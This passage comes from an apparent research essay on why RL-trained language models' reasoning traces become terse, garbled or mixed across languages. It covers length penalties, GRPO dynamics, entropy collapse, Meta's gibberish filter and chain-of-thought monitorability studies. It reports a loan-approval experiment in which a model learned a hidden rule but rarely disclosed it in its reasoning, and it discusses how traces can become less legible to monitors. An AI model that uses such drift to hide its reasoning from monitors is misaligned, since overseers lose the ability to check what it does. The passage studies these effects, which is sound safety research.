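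The evidence that the penalty made the reasoning terser is weak. 1a3orn compared early and late parts of a trace, not early and late stages of training. A per-token penalty penalizes an unnecessary word equally at the beginning and the end, so it does not by itself explain why the model becomes terser as the trace goes on. Imitation explains this more easily. People's notes often get shorter as they settle into a problem, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it has already written.

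DeepSeek's variants allow a partial comparison. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. If the penalty causes the shorthand, Speciale should use less of it on the same puzzles. But DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs, so a difference between the two models could have another cause.

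### Dense text that a model can still read

Directed compression could go much further than dropping verbs only if a model can work with text that people cannot easily read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, tested whether models can read such text. They did no training, and instead asked models to compress documents without regard for human readers, using words from any language along with symbols, arrows and emojis. By their measure, the compressed text kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

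In a test with ten long passages and three multiple-choice questions on each, university students answered less accurately from the compressed versions than from the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. The compressed text was also very unlike ordinary writing. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 9.6 on the originals, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 177 on the compressed versions.

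Other models could often read the text, so it was not a private code. On 214 questions, a DeepSeek model scored 94.4% with the full documents and 90.2% with versions that GPT-5.4 had compressed. It scored 78.5% with its own compressed versions and 69.6% with Kimi's. Part of the difference is probably due to how much text each model removed. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text, less than any other model tested, while Gemini removed more than 95%.

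These results show that extreme compression is possible in principle, but they come from compressing finished documents, where the model has the full content in front of it. A model solving a problem has to produce each new step from the dense text it has written so far, which is harder and which Zhu and colleagues did not test. They also found that stronger compression often made the reading model write a longer trace of its own before answering. In a reasoning trace, a length penalty would apply to that extra text as well.

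The high perplexity of dense multilingual text also suggests that training would have little of it to reinforce unless a prompt asked for it, because a model rarely samples long stretches in which nearly every token has low probability. Training can much more easily reach a familiar terse style like the one in DeepSeek V3.2's traces.

### A model trained to write less

A more direct test needs a model trained for brevity. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) produced one in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions. They sampled eight responses to each question and penalised length only when all eight were correct. Responses up to the median length were not penalised. Above the median, the deduction rose steadily with length to a full point for the longest response, which therefore earned the same reward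 as a wrong answer.

They then tested the model on the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond and on 60 AIME mathematics problems. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the trace. "Monitorability" here is the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product).

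| Training steps | Median tokens, GPQA | Coverage, GPQA | Monitorability, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 881 | 3.670 | 3.794 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| 100 | 367 | 3.394 | 3.617 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| 200 | 261 | 3.235 | 3.480 | 44.3% | 58.8% |

Monitorability fell mostly because reasoning was missing. The square of average monitorability cannot exceed average coverage multiplied by average legibility. After 200 steps, average monitorability was 3.480 and average coverage was 3.235, so average legibility was at least 3.480²/3.235, or about 3.74 out of 4. Legibility can therefore have fallen by no more than 0.26, while coverage fell by 0.44. But a model gave these ratings, and it may find clipped text easier to read than a person would, even when instructed to judge for an unaided human reader.

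The average trace on GPQA-Diamond fell 66%, from 70.8 sentences to 24.1, while median tokens fell by 66% or 70%, depending on the evaluation. The model therefore wrote about a third as many sentences, each nearly as long as before. It also lost 19 percentage points on AIME, even though the penalty applied only to questions on which all eight responses were correct. This suggests that the model did less reasoning rather than packing the same reasoning into fewer tokens, which should have shortened its sentences and preserved its accuracy.

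Anwar and colleagues partly reversed the loss by training the compressed model further, with a reward for traces that made its output more predictable. This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. Much of that recovery may come from the traces being longer. The retrained model used a median of 384 tokens and scored 3.66, but the halfway checkpoint had already scored 3.62 with 367. On AIME, the halfway checkpoint scored slightly higher than the retrained model at a similar length. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also finds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

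Training can sometimes shorten a model's reasoning a great deal with little harm. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied Kimi's length penalty to Qwen3-8B, its traces became 65% shorter and slightly more useful to other models trying to predict its answers to related questions. In most of the 15 combinations of model and method they tested, the traces became less useful for such predictions, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Monitors could still usually detect from a short trace when a hint had influenced the answer. Where detection got worse, the decline correlated with how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's, not with their absolute length. A model whose traces start out repetitive can cut a lot of text before it has to change its wording.

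### What to look for

If directed compression is happening, tokens per step should fall along with tokens per trace. But total length can fall without shorter steps, as in the GPT-OSS-120B results, where traces got much shorter while sentences stayed about as long as before. Repetitive gibberish like o3's doesn't fit directed compression either, unless it somehow shortens the rest of the trace. A trace can also use fewer tokens per step and stay readable. 1a3orn points out that a good essay is readable even though it carries far more information per word than a typical trace.

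Stronger length penalties should have stronger effects, but a larger coefficient does not always make the penalty stronger. Under GRPO, raising the deduction from 0.0001 to 0.001 per token changes nothing in a group where every answer is correct, because the advantages are already +1 and −1. In the earlier group with one wrong answer, the same change widens the gap in advantage between the short and long correct responses from about 0.02 to 0.22. Varying only the coefficient could therefore show little effect on easy questions even if length pressure does make reasoning less readable. Varying a token budget avoids part of this problem, and *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* includes runs that do this.

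If reward favours shorter reasoning, separate runs should also develop similar shorthand. Dropping "is" without harming the answer saves a token whatever the random seed, whereas random drift should take each run in a different direction. Similar shorthand in every run would count against random drift, but it would not show that the reward caused the shorthand, because runs that start from the same model also start with the same human note-taking style. Testing which explanation is right would require more runs from the same starting model without the length penalty.

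## The case that accidents turn into habits

A wording can spread by chance even if it saves no tokens and improves no answers. Suppose that a model writes eight responses to a question, four right and four wrong, so that each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. By chance, the word "lantern" appears in two of the right responses and one of the wrong ones, so its net weight is 1 + 1 − 1, or +1. The five responses without the word include two right answers and three wrong ones, for a net weight of −1. The update therefore makes the model a little more likely to write "lantern" when it next answers a similar question.

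If the word lands in three of the eight responses at random, its net weight is +1 or −1 with probability 6/14 each, and +3 or −3 with probability 1/14 each. The mean is zero, so the word's gains and losses should cancel over many training runs.

But a developer usually releases a model from one run, and within one run the luck may not cancel out. After a hundred such groups, the total is typically about 15 points above or below zero. For illustration, if each point multiplied the odds of "lantern" appearing by 1.1, a total of 15 points in its favour would raise its frequency from three responses in eight to about seven in ten, while 15 points against it would lower that to about one in eight.

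Once the word is very common, luck has less effect on how often it appears, even though its later luck is no better. If all eight responses contain "lantern", the four +1s and four −1s cancel exactly and the word gets no push. A word that appears in 99% of responses will appear in all eight about 92% of the time, so chance rarely makes it less common. A word that has almost vanished stays rare for the same reason. Luck that averages to zero over many runs can therefore fix a habit in one of them.

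*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, a forum post, proposes that training reinforces odd words because the average reward rises. That would not happen under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. When seven of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.38, while the wrong one has −2.65. As the model improves, an odd word in a correct response receives less reinforcement.

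Words that start out very rare are less likely to become common by luck. At the same illustrative rate, a word needs a lead of about 72 points to become a thousand times more frequent, and chance typically produces a lead that large only after some 5,000 occurrences. But a vocabulary can have over a hundred thousand tokens, and about one in 740 would get a lead three times the typical size, so it would need only about 600 occurrences. Luck alone could therefore make a few words conspicuously common in a long training run, and those words should differ from one run to the next.

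### Credit by association

The spandrel account holds that training can also reinforce an oddity because it regularly appears alongside something that works. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins several important games in red socks and then always wears them. In a language model, a successful response might happen to repeat a word after some good reasoning, and training then makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely.

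Suppose that half of a model's responses find the key step in a problem. Those responses succeed 80% of the time, and the others 20%. The model stumbles in half of the responses that find the step and in a tenth of those that don't. The stumble has no effect on the answer, yet responses that contain one are right 70% of the time, compared with 50% overall. Their average advantage, measured in standard deviations of reward, is +0.4. The advantages of a hundred such responses would add up to about +40, whereas if stumbling were unrelated to success, the total would typically be about 10 above or below zero.

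That comparison exaggerates how much training strengthens the stumble, because it leaves out the responses that found the key step and carried on smoothly. Those also succeed 80% of the time, so they get the same average advantage of +0.6 as the ones that stumbled. At that point in the trace, stumbling can become more likely only if carrying on smoothly becomes less likely, and equal rewards don't shift the balance between them on average.

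The stumble can still spread in two other ways. First, as the key step becomes more common, so does the stumble that tends to follow it. If training raises the share of responses that find the step from 50% to 90%, stumbles rise from 30% of responses to 46%, even though the model is no more likely to stumble after the step than it was before training. Second, a neural network uses the same weights in many contexts, so an update that strengthens the good reasoning may also strengthen whatever tends to follow it. Measuring the size of this second effect would require experiments.

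Unlike the luck explanation, the association explanation predicts that separate runs from the same starting model will develop the same odd wording, and that this wording will increase as accuracy rises. This is because the link between the odd wording and good reasoning already exists in the starting model. 1a3orn expects that removing the odd words would harm performance slightly or not at all.

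### Reasoning left over from earlier training

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph describes how a habit could form without an initial coincidence. A pattern may help the model early in training, stop helping later, and remain because nothing removes it. Biddulph had assumed that reinforcement learning would make every token of a trace useful, but came to think that many patterns are left over from earlier in training, like an animal's vestigial organs.

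His main example is an experiment from *Do models say what they learn?* by Arditi and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications, and rewarded decisions that matched a simple hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned nationality in its reasoning.

Early in such training, a trace that mentions nationality as a reason to approve would steer the model toward the rewarded answer, so the update would reinforce that trace. Training also teaches the model to use nationality directly when it writes its recommendation. Once it can do this, traces with and without the mention earn the same reward, so whatever mixture of traces the model happens to write by then can persist indefinitely.

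Arditi and colleagues also varied the rule, and the results fit this picture. After training, the model tended to mention the relevant attribute more if mentioning it had gone with correct answers before training, and less if it had gone with wrong ones. Under a perverse rule such as "approve if net income is below zero", a model that brings up income will usually draw the sensible conclusion and lose reward. It earns more by ignoring income or focusing on an irrelevant detail, such as the applicant's master's degree.

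Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need its reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to give a recommendation immediately. Accuracy was 99.5% with reasoning and 73.6% without it, or 81.3% without it when the prompt asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph attributes the loss to the situation being unfamiliar, since the model had always written a trace first. If that is right, a trained model can come to depend on having a trace even when the trace's content doesn't help.

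The prompt result gives him some support, because rewording the prompt recovered nearly eight points without any reasoning. But the loss is larger than he suggests when he calls it small. Even with the better prompt, errors rose from one application in 200 to about one in five. The experiment cannot show whether accuracy fell because the model was unused to answering without its reasoning or because the reasoning really helped. The same doubt applies to the deletion test in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, where accuracy fell heavily without the illegible text.

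Jozdien, commenting on 1a3orn's essay, takes a position between useful and useless, calling the strange tokens "vestigially useful". Each token requires another pass through the network, and those passes might help regardless of what the words are. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked effectively in place of a readable chain of thought.

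A length penalty should tend to remove vestigial text, since it can determine the advantages when every response in a group is correct. One reader of Biddulph's post expects purely outcome-based training with such a penalty to remove most of this text, at least on questions like those in training, and Biddulph largely agrees. So vestigial reasoning explains long passages that don't contribute to the answer, in models trained without pressure on length, better than it explains a terse style like DeepSeek V3.2's.

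### What entropy collapse can and cannot do

An accident can go on competing with plain wording for as long as the model samples both. Entropy collapse ends the competition by making one of them very rare. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly without any penalty to preserve variety. Over 2,400 training steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200. They found that accuracy $R$ and average entropy per token $H$ closely followed

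$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The quantity $e^H$ is the perplexity, so the relation is a straight line: accuracy rises as the effective number of options per token falls toward one, where it reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. For a sense of scale, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If the units are nats, that is a fall from about 1.21 effective options per token to 1.07.

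Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because studies with other models or training data found different patterns. Their explanation of why entropy falls is more general. For a token $w$ with probability $\pi(w)$ and advantage $A(w)$, one update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(w),\ \pi(w)A(w)\big)$$

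Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that succeed are the ones the model already favoured, and rises when a rare token succeeds. The covariance stayed positive throughout the training run in which Cui and colleagues measured it.

Entropy collapse cannot by itself turn a rare phrase into the usual one. Suppose a model chooses a plain phrase 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the plain phrase climbs to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. For the odd phrase to take over, entropy would first have to rise to 0.69, where the two are equally likely, before falling back to 0.33 when the odd phrase reached 90%. Luck, association or a reward advantage has to make the odd phrase the more likely one, and collapse may then make it permanent.

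In most contexts, a pretrained model starts out giving ordinary language the highest probability, so entropy collapse should usually lock in plain English. An oddity would have to become common early, or in contexts where more than one token was still likely. Such contexts can remain even when average entropy is very low. If 5% of tokens were even choices between two options and the rest were fully predictable, average entropy would be only 0.035 nats.

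Loss of variety affects wording. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 responses to each problem and grouped those with similar character sequences. On a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 23.6 distinct groups of correct responses, and its counterpart after reinforcement learning averaged 5.8. For wrong responses, the average fell from 54.4 to 4.6. Because the measure compares characters, it counts differences in phrasing as well as in method. It does not show whether the surviving phrasings were stranger than the ones that disappeared.

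*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the main cause of entropy collapse is tokens with positive advantages, which are the ones training reinforces. It also finds that the clipping threshold, the use of samples from older versions of the model and the diversity of the training data affect the collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025) proves, for a simplified case, that clipping in GRPO biases entropy even when rewards are random and there is nothing to learn. A software setting unrelated to which wording works could therefore strengthen or weaken a habit.

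Preserving variety does not reliably fix odd wording. Cui and colleagues propose two methods that restrict updates on the tokens contributing most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, one of these methods kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did once GRPO's had levelled off. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2. These benchmarks grade only answers, though, and a method that preserves alternative wordings also preserves strange ones. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy grows so high that noise obscures the learning signal and training gets worse at crediting the right tokens. Training runs with a higher sampling temperature or an explicit entropy bonus can test the effect on wording directly.

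### Falling entropy and monitoring

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) mostly found that traces became more informative to monitors as entropy fell, the opposite of what we would expect if collapse usually locked in obscure reasoning. They trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. Most runs lasted 800 steps, and the longest lasted 1,200. They then put hints into test questions and asked a monitor model to judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears.

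On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the correlation between entropy and this score across versions of the smaller model was about −0.82. Lower entropy also went with better monitoring on most of the other tests. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models had settled on a narrower set of valid reasoning patterns, which were easier for the monitor to follow.

The improvement came mainly at the start. With training on mathematics alone, the score peaked at 0.11 above the starting model's in the first 300 steps, then fell by 0.04. With training on all the data together, it rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 after that. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints somewhat overstates the early gains and makes any later progress look smaller.

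These results count against the idea that losing variety generally makes reasoning opaque, but they are weaker evidence about language drift. Entropy and monitorability both change as training proceeds, so one need not cause the other. A clumsy or partly garbled trace could also score well, because traces earn a higher score for revealing a hint. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains were accompanied by more attention to the question and, often, less attention from the answer to the reasoning, and they warn that high scores could give a false sense of security. Even 1,200 steps on a small model may be too few for it to develop the habits that people have noticed in frontier systems.

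One comparison by Xiong and colleagues fits the accident account better. They trained the smaller model separately on easy and hard mathematics problems, the hard ones being those it solved in at most half of 16 attempts. After 400 steps, the average monitoring score was 0.39 with the easy set and 0.21 with the hard set. On mathematics questions, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, so training on hard problems gives each accident in a correct response more influence. Xiong and colleagues instead explain the difference by saying that, with few correct answers to reinforce, the model never develops consistent reasoning patterns. Examining the wording of the traces could help decide between these explanations.

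### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on its Code World Model, an open model for programming research, gives the clearest developer's account of an accident becoming more common. Meta trained the model with a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Gibberish became rarer early in reinforcement learning because it usually lowered the reward. It could increase later, when some responses containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. The problem was worst in agentic software engineering, where the model fixes bugs in real code by running commands and editing files.

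In that setting, an accidental lapse into garbled text is unusually likely to go unpenalized. A single attempt could run to 128 turns and about 131,000 tokens, and one reward at the end applied to everything the model wrote. If the hidden tests passed, a garbled passage in turn 40 was rewarded along with the edit that fixed the fault. The model could also recover from such a passage, because the next command returned ordinary text. In a short algebra solution, the same passage would be more likely to spoil the answer.

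The early fall in gibberish and its later rise are compatible. Gibberish that derails a solution loses reward, so training removes it first. The gibberish that remains is increasingly harmless, and chance or association can make it more common. This is an inference from the pattern, and *CWM* does not report how often gibberish occurred at each stage.

Meta's countermeasure was to reject any response containing a token that was both rare in general and very improbable where it appeared. The tokenizer numbers its 128,256 tokens roughly from common to rare, and the rule considered only those numbered above 100,000. The model also had to have given the token a probability below

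$$e^{-\ln(128{,}256)-2}\approx\frac{1}{948{,}000}$$

which is about a seventh of what each token would get if the model chose completely at random. According to *CWM*, this stopped any increase in gibberish and worked better than detectors based on probability and position alone.

The filter's success is good evidence that the gibberish grew because these responses were being reinforced. If it had grown for another reason, rejecting them should not have stopped it. *CWM* also gives evidence against blaming entropy collapse for this kind of gibberish. It interprets the rare tokens as a sign of high entropy, with the model giving too much weight to unlikely options, and Meta had loosened the upper clip to prevent collapse.

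Such a filter catches an odd token only while that token is still improbable. Once training had made a repeated word like o3's "marinade" likely in its context, the word would pass the filter, even if it looked strange to a reader.

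## The case that other languages are already within easy reach

When a bilingual model puts a Chinese word into an English trace, the word may be neither rare nor improbable, so a filter like Meta's would miss it. The model already learned a second vocabulary with settled meanings during pretraining, so language mixing could start more easily than other kinds of odd wording.

The Chinese word 至少, which means "at least", could be easy for a model to use. The model may already give it a fair probability where "at least" would fit. It may also take fewer tokens, for example if the tokenizer stores it as one token and splits "at least" into two.

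The more probable a word is, the more often training gets a chance to reinforce it. DeepSeek sampled 512 responses at each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all. Suppose each response has two places where "at least" would fit. If the model writes 至少 in one of every thousand such places, the word will appear more than 10,000 times during training, even if it never becomes more common. An invented abbreviation with a probability of one in a billion would have about a 1% chance of appearing even once. A KL anchor creates a much smaller gap between the two. At the anchored optimum with β at 0.001, 至少 needs a reward advantage of about 0.007 to become as common as the plain phrase, and the invented abbreviation needs about 0.021.

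The number of tokens matters mainly when the reward depends on length. R1-Zero had no length penalty, and its responses grew longer during training, so saving tokens is a poor explanation for its language mixing. A foreign word could also raise the reward by making a correct answer more likely, in which case training would reinforce it for a reason other than brevity.

### How many tokens another language saves

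Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, measured how many fewer tokens whole reasoning traces used in languages other than English. They used English instructions to tell three open reasoning models to reason in one of seven other languages and give the final answer in English. The questions came from four sets of mathematics problems, and each model answered every question 16 times. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,816 tokens when it reasoned in English and 21.1% fewer in Chinese. The reduction was largest in Korean, at 43.9%, and smallest in Hindi, at 7.7%.

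The accuracy measure estimates how often at least one of four attempts is both correct and in the requested language. R1 scored 0.87 in English and about 0.83 in Chinese. The gap depended on difficulty. Switching to Chinese did not lower the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems, but lowered it by 11% on the 2024 AIME and 5% on the 2025 AIME.

A length penalty could make that trade worthwhile. Chinese saves about 805 tokens and loses about 0.04 in accuracy, so if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the saving offsets the loss at a penalty of 0.00005 per token. The earlier examples used twice that penalty, which would favour Chinese. But the accuracy measure allows four attempts, while training scores each attempt separately, so the real loss of accuracy could be larger than 0.04.

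Compact wording only partly explains why the non-English traces are shorter. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate them into English, and the translations were still shorter than the traces R1 had written in English. GPT-4o may have trimmed some repetition as it translated. Unless that explains the difference, R1 reasons at less length in other languages.

GPT-4o also compared its translations of R1's Chinese traces with R1's English traces for clarity, logic and efficiency, on problems that R1 had solved in both languages. On MATH500 it preferred the translations 55.7% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. It may have favored them because they were its own. Still, a trace written entirely in Chinese seems to be about as easy to follow as an English one for a reader who has a translator.

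### R1-Zero and the reward for keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, and attributes this to the base model's training in several languages, especially those two. During R1's later training, DeepSeek saw mixing particularly when the training questions came in several languages. The probability account would predict this, because text in a language makes further text in that language more likely.

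A limitation of the finished R1 is also consistent with this case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the work, that R1 may reason in English even when the question is in a language other than Chinese or English. They suggest that the base model gets better results in Chinese and English because it mainly uses those languages.

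To reduce the mixing, DeepSeek gave R1 a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. A 1,000-word English trace with 20 Chinese words would lose 0.02, so mixing languages would still increase the expected reward if those words raised the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. Like a small length penalty, the rule has a stronger effect when every response in a group is correct.

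*DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance. The comparison used a distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) with 7 billion parameters. With the reward, its mathematics scores stayed comparable and its coding scores dropped a little.

This result, which Sullivan and Koller cite alongside Theorem 3, is only weak evidence that mixing languages helps. Any extra reward competes with correctness for the same updates, so it can lower accuracy whatever behavior it rewards. If Chinese words were useful for reasoning in general, accuracy on mathematics should have fallen too.

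Comparing the full-sized models doesn't settle the matter, because DeepSeek changed several things between R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. An intermediate version, fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational traces, scored 59.0%, and reinforcement learning with the language reward then raised the score to 74.0%. The large drop therefore came before the language reward was introduced, and Guo and colleagues, who report these scores, attribute it to the small size of the fine-tuning set. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, scores rose at each stage, from 50.0% to 57.5% to 63.5%.

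### Which training stage brings mixing

Li and colleagues used Chinese and English versions of MATH500 to compare models from successive stages of training. They removed mathematical notation and counted a switch wherever the remaining text changed language. The table gives results for the Chinese version.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
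| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the stage that triggers language mixing. On their account, models learn a little of it from web text, then fine-tuning and human feedback suppress it, and it returns once rewards depend only on the answer.

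The two DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero did, although only R1 had a reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may be responsible. They always took the most probable token, so an English word with a 20% chance would never appear, while in DeepSeek's own training runs it would have appeared one time in five. R1-Zero switched less often but stayed in the other language longer, and the share of its text in that language was about twice R1's (last column).

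The paper calls the claim about RLVR preliminary. The RLVR models usually went through other training, including fine-tuning, and no two models in the table differ only in whether they had RLVR.

The direction of the switching is more informative, because nearly all of it was from Chinese into English. On the English version of the same problems, none of these models switched on more than 0.6% of them. If the models switched mainly to use fewer tokens, one would expect them to move toward Chinese, since Ahuja and colleagues found whole traces shorter in Chinese than in English for all three of their models, including one from the QwQ family. Movement toward English makes more sense if English is the more familiar language for mathematics to these models. Individual English words can still be shorter, such as "undefined", which is also less ambiguous than its usual Chinese equivalents.

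QwQ-32B-Preview also switched to English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which it may have learned from fine-tuning data. Sometimes it changed language altogether when it was stuck. Li and colleagues wonder whether this helps it make a fresh attempt, but report that it often still failed. Longer traces had slightly more switches per token, and harder problems produced longer traces.

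### Whether mixed responses score better

To see how RLVR could increase language mixing, Li and colleagues gave English problems from MATH500 to versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved at different points in a GRPO run. They then compared the scores of responses that mixed languages with the scores of those that didn't.

| Training step | Responses that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
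|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

If mixed-language responses consistently earned higher rewards than the other responses in their groups, that would point to directed change, because random drift predicts no average difference. It wouldn't prove that the foreign words helped, since they might only accompany good reasoning, like the stumble in the earlier example.

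The study is very small, apparently with 64 responses per version, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64 and the average scores also fit that total. If so, the gap at step 0 depends on 16 mixed responses and has a standard error of about 0.14, nearly as large as the gap itself. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, but there were only nine. A response also counts as mixed if it switches language even once, so the 100% at the end does not measure how much of the text was in Chinese.

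There is a further problem with the comparison. Li and colleagues report each score relative to a group average, which at step 0 works out at 0.320. That is exactly the average of all the responses at that step, a quarter of them scoring 0.438 and three quarters scoring 0.281. The same holds at the other steps. So the "group" appears to be every response to every problem, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem. If the model happened to mix languages more on the easier problems, mixed responses would come out ahead in this table and have no advantage at all in training. (The bias could also go the other way, given that QwQ-32B-Preview mixed more on long, hard problems.)

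The result is suggestive because language mixing and accuracy rose together, and mixed responses were more accurate than unmixed ones at four of the five steps that allow a comparison. A larger sample, scored problem by problem, would show whether mixed responses tend to get higher rewards than unmixed responses to the same problem, which would lead GRPO to reinforce mixing.

### What happens when software forbids the second language

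A more direct test is to stop the model from switching languages. Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the Chinese version of MATH500 and blocked all English words as it wrote. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a drop of about 28 problems out of 500 that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

The same restriction improved accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination. The model does better on these questions in Chinese, probably because similar ones appear mostly in Chinese in its training data, but without the restriction it still drifts into English. So the model seems to have a general tendency to switch languages, even where switching lowers its accuracy.

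A drop in accuracy when English is blocked also doesn't show that mixing languages was useful when training reinforced it. By the time of the test, the model had learned to write certain terms and stock phrases in English. Blocking English forces it to write text it would rarely have produced, which can itself lower accuracy, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained from the start to keep to Chinese might have lost no accuracy.

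Their tests of individual switches avoid some of this trouble. At a single point in a trace, they either prevented a switch the model was about to make or forced one where it could have continued in either language. They then let the model finish and compared the answers with and without the switch. At 82% of about 12,000 such points from MATH500, the switch didn't affect whether the answer was correct. It turned a wrong answer into a right one at 10.5% of the points and a right answer into a wrong one at 7.8%.

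Almost any change to a trace can alter what follows, so some answers would flip even if the language were irrelevant, but roughly as many flips should then help as harm. Instead, 1,260 were helpful and 932 harmful, which suggests a small average benefit. The evidence is weaker than these totals imply because many of the points come from the same problems. Based on these figures, most individual switches seem to neither raise nor lower the reward, but a long training run might still amplify the small average benefit.

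Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which switches would help, and used it to allow, block or force them. This raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the examination questions, averaged over five random splits. Each test split had only about 24 examination questions, so the second gain is less than one extra correct answer per split. These results fit a crude habit better than the deliberate strategy they describe. Mixing languages seems to help slightly more often than it hurts, and an outside controller can improve it.

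### A rise in GPT-5.3-Codex

Language mixing also appears in a recent commercial model whose traces are mostly in English. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in 2026, Apollo Research found in its tests that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. We would expect sensible replacements if a model has several words for an idea within reach. The higher frequency in loops is harder to explain if models switch because another language is more precise or compact, since that should happen at least as much when reasoning is going well. A word from another language might help to break a loop,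 or the same loss of control might produce both the loop and the word.

The three OpenAI models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so their figures can't show what caused the rise. The figures also exclude mixing with languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish.

### What it costs to reward one language strictly

DeepSeek's language reward left room for a trade between consistency and accuracy. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, designed a reward to rule that trade out. They adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese, which has about 85 million speakers but little written text. Their reward was

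$$R=m\,g\left(\tfrac12 r_t+\tfrac12 r_a\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the score for the task, and $r_a$ covers features such as the length of the reasoning. The factor $g$ is 0 if the response has the wrong format and 1 otherwise. The multiplier $m$ depends on the language. For a Cantonese question, it is 1 for a response in Cantonese, 0.1 for one in the Mandarin-based standard written language, and 0 if most of the text is in Latin letters. It also falls if the model uses too many simplified characters, since Hong Kong writes in traditional ones. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore earns little or nothing. If language had been one more item in $r_a$, it would have accounted for only an eighth of the score.

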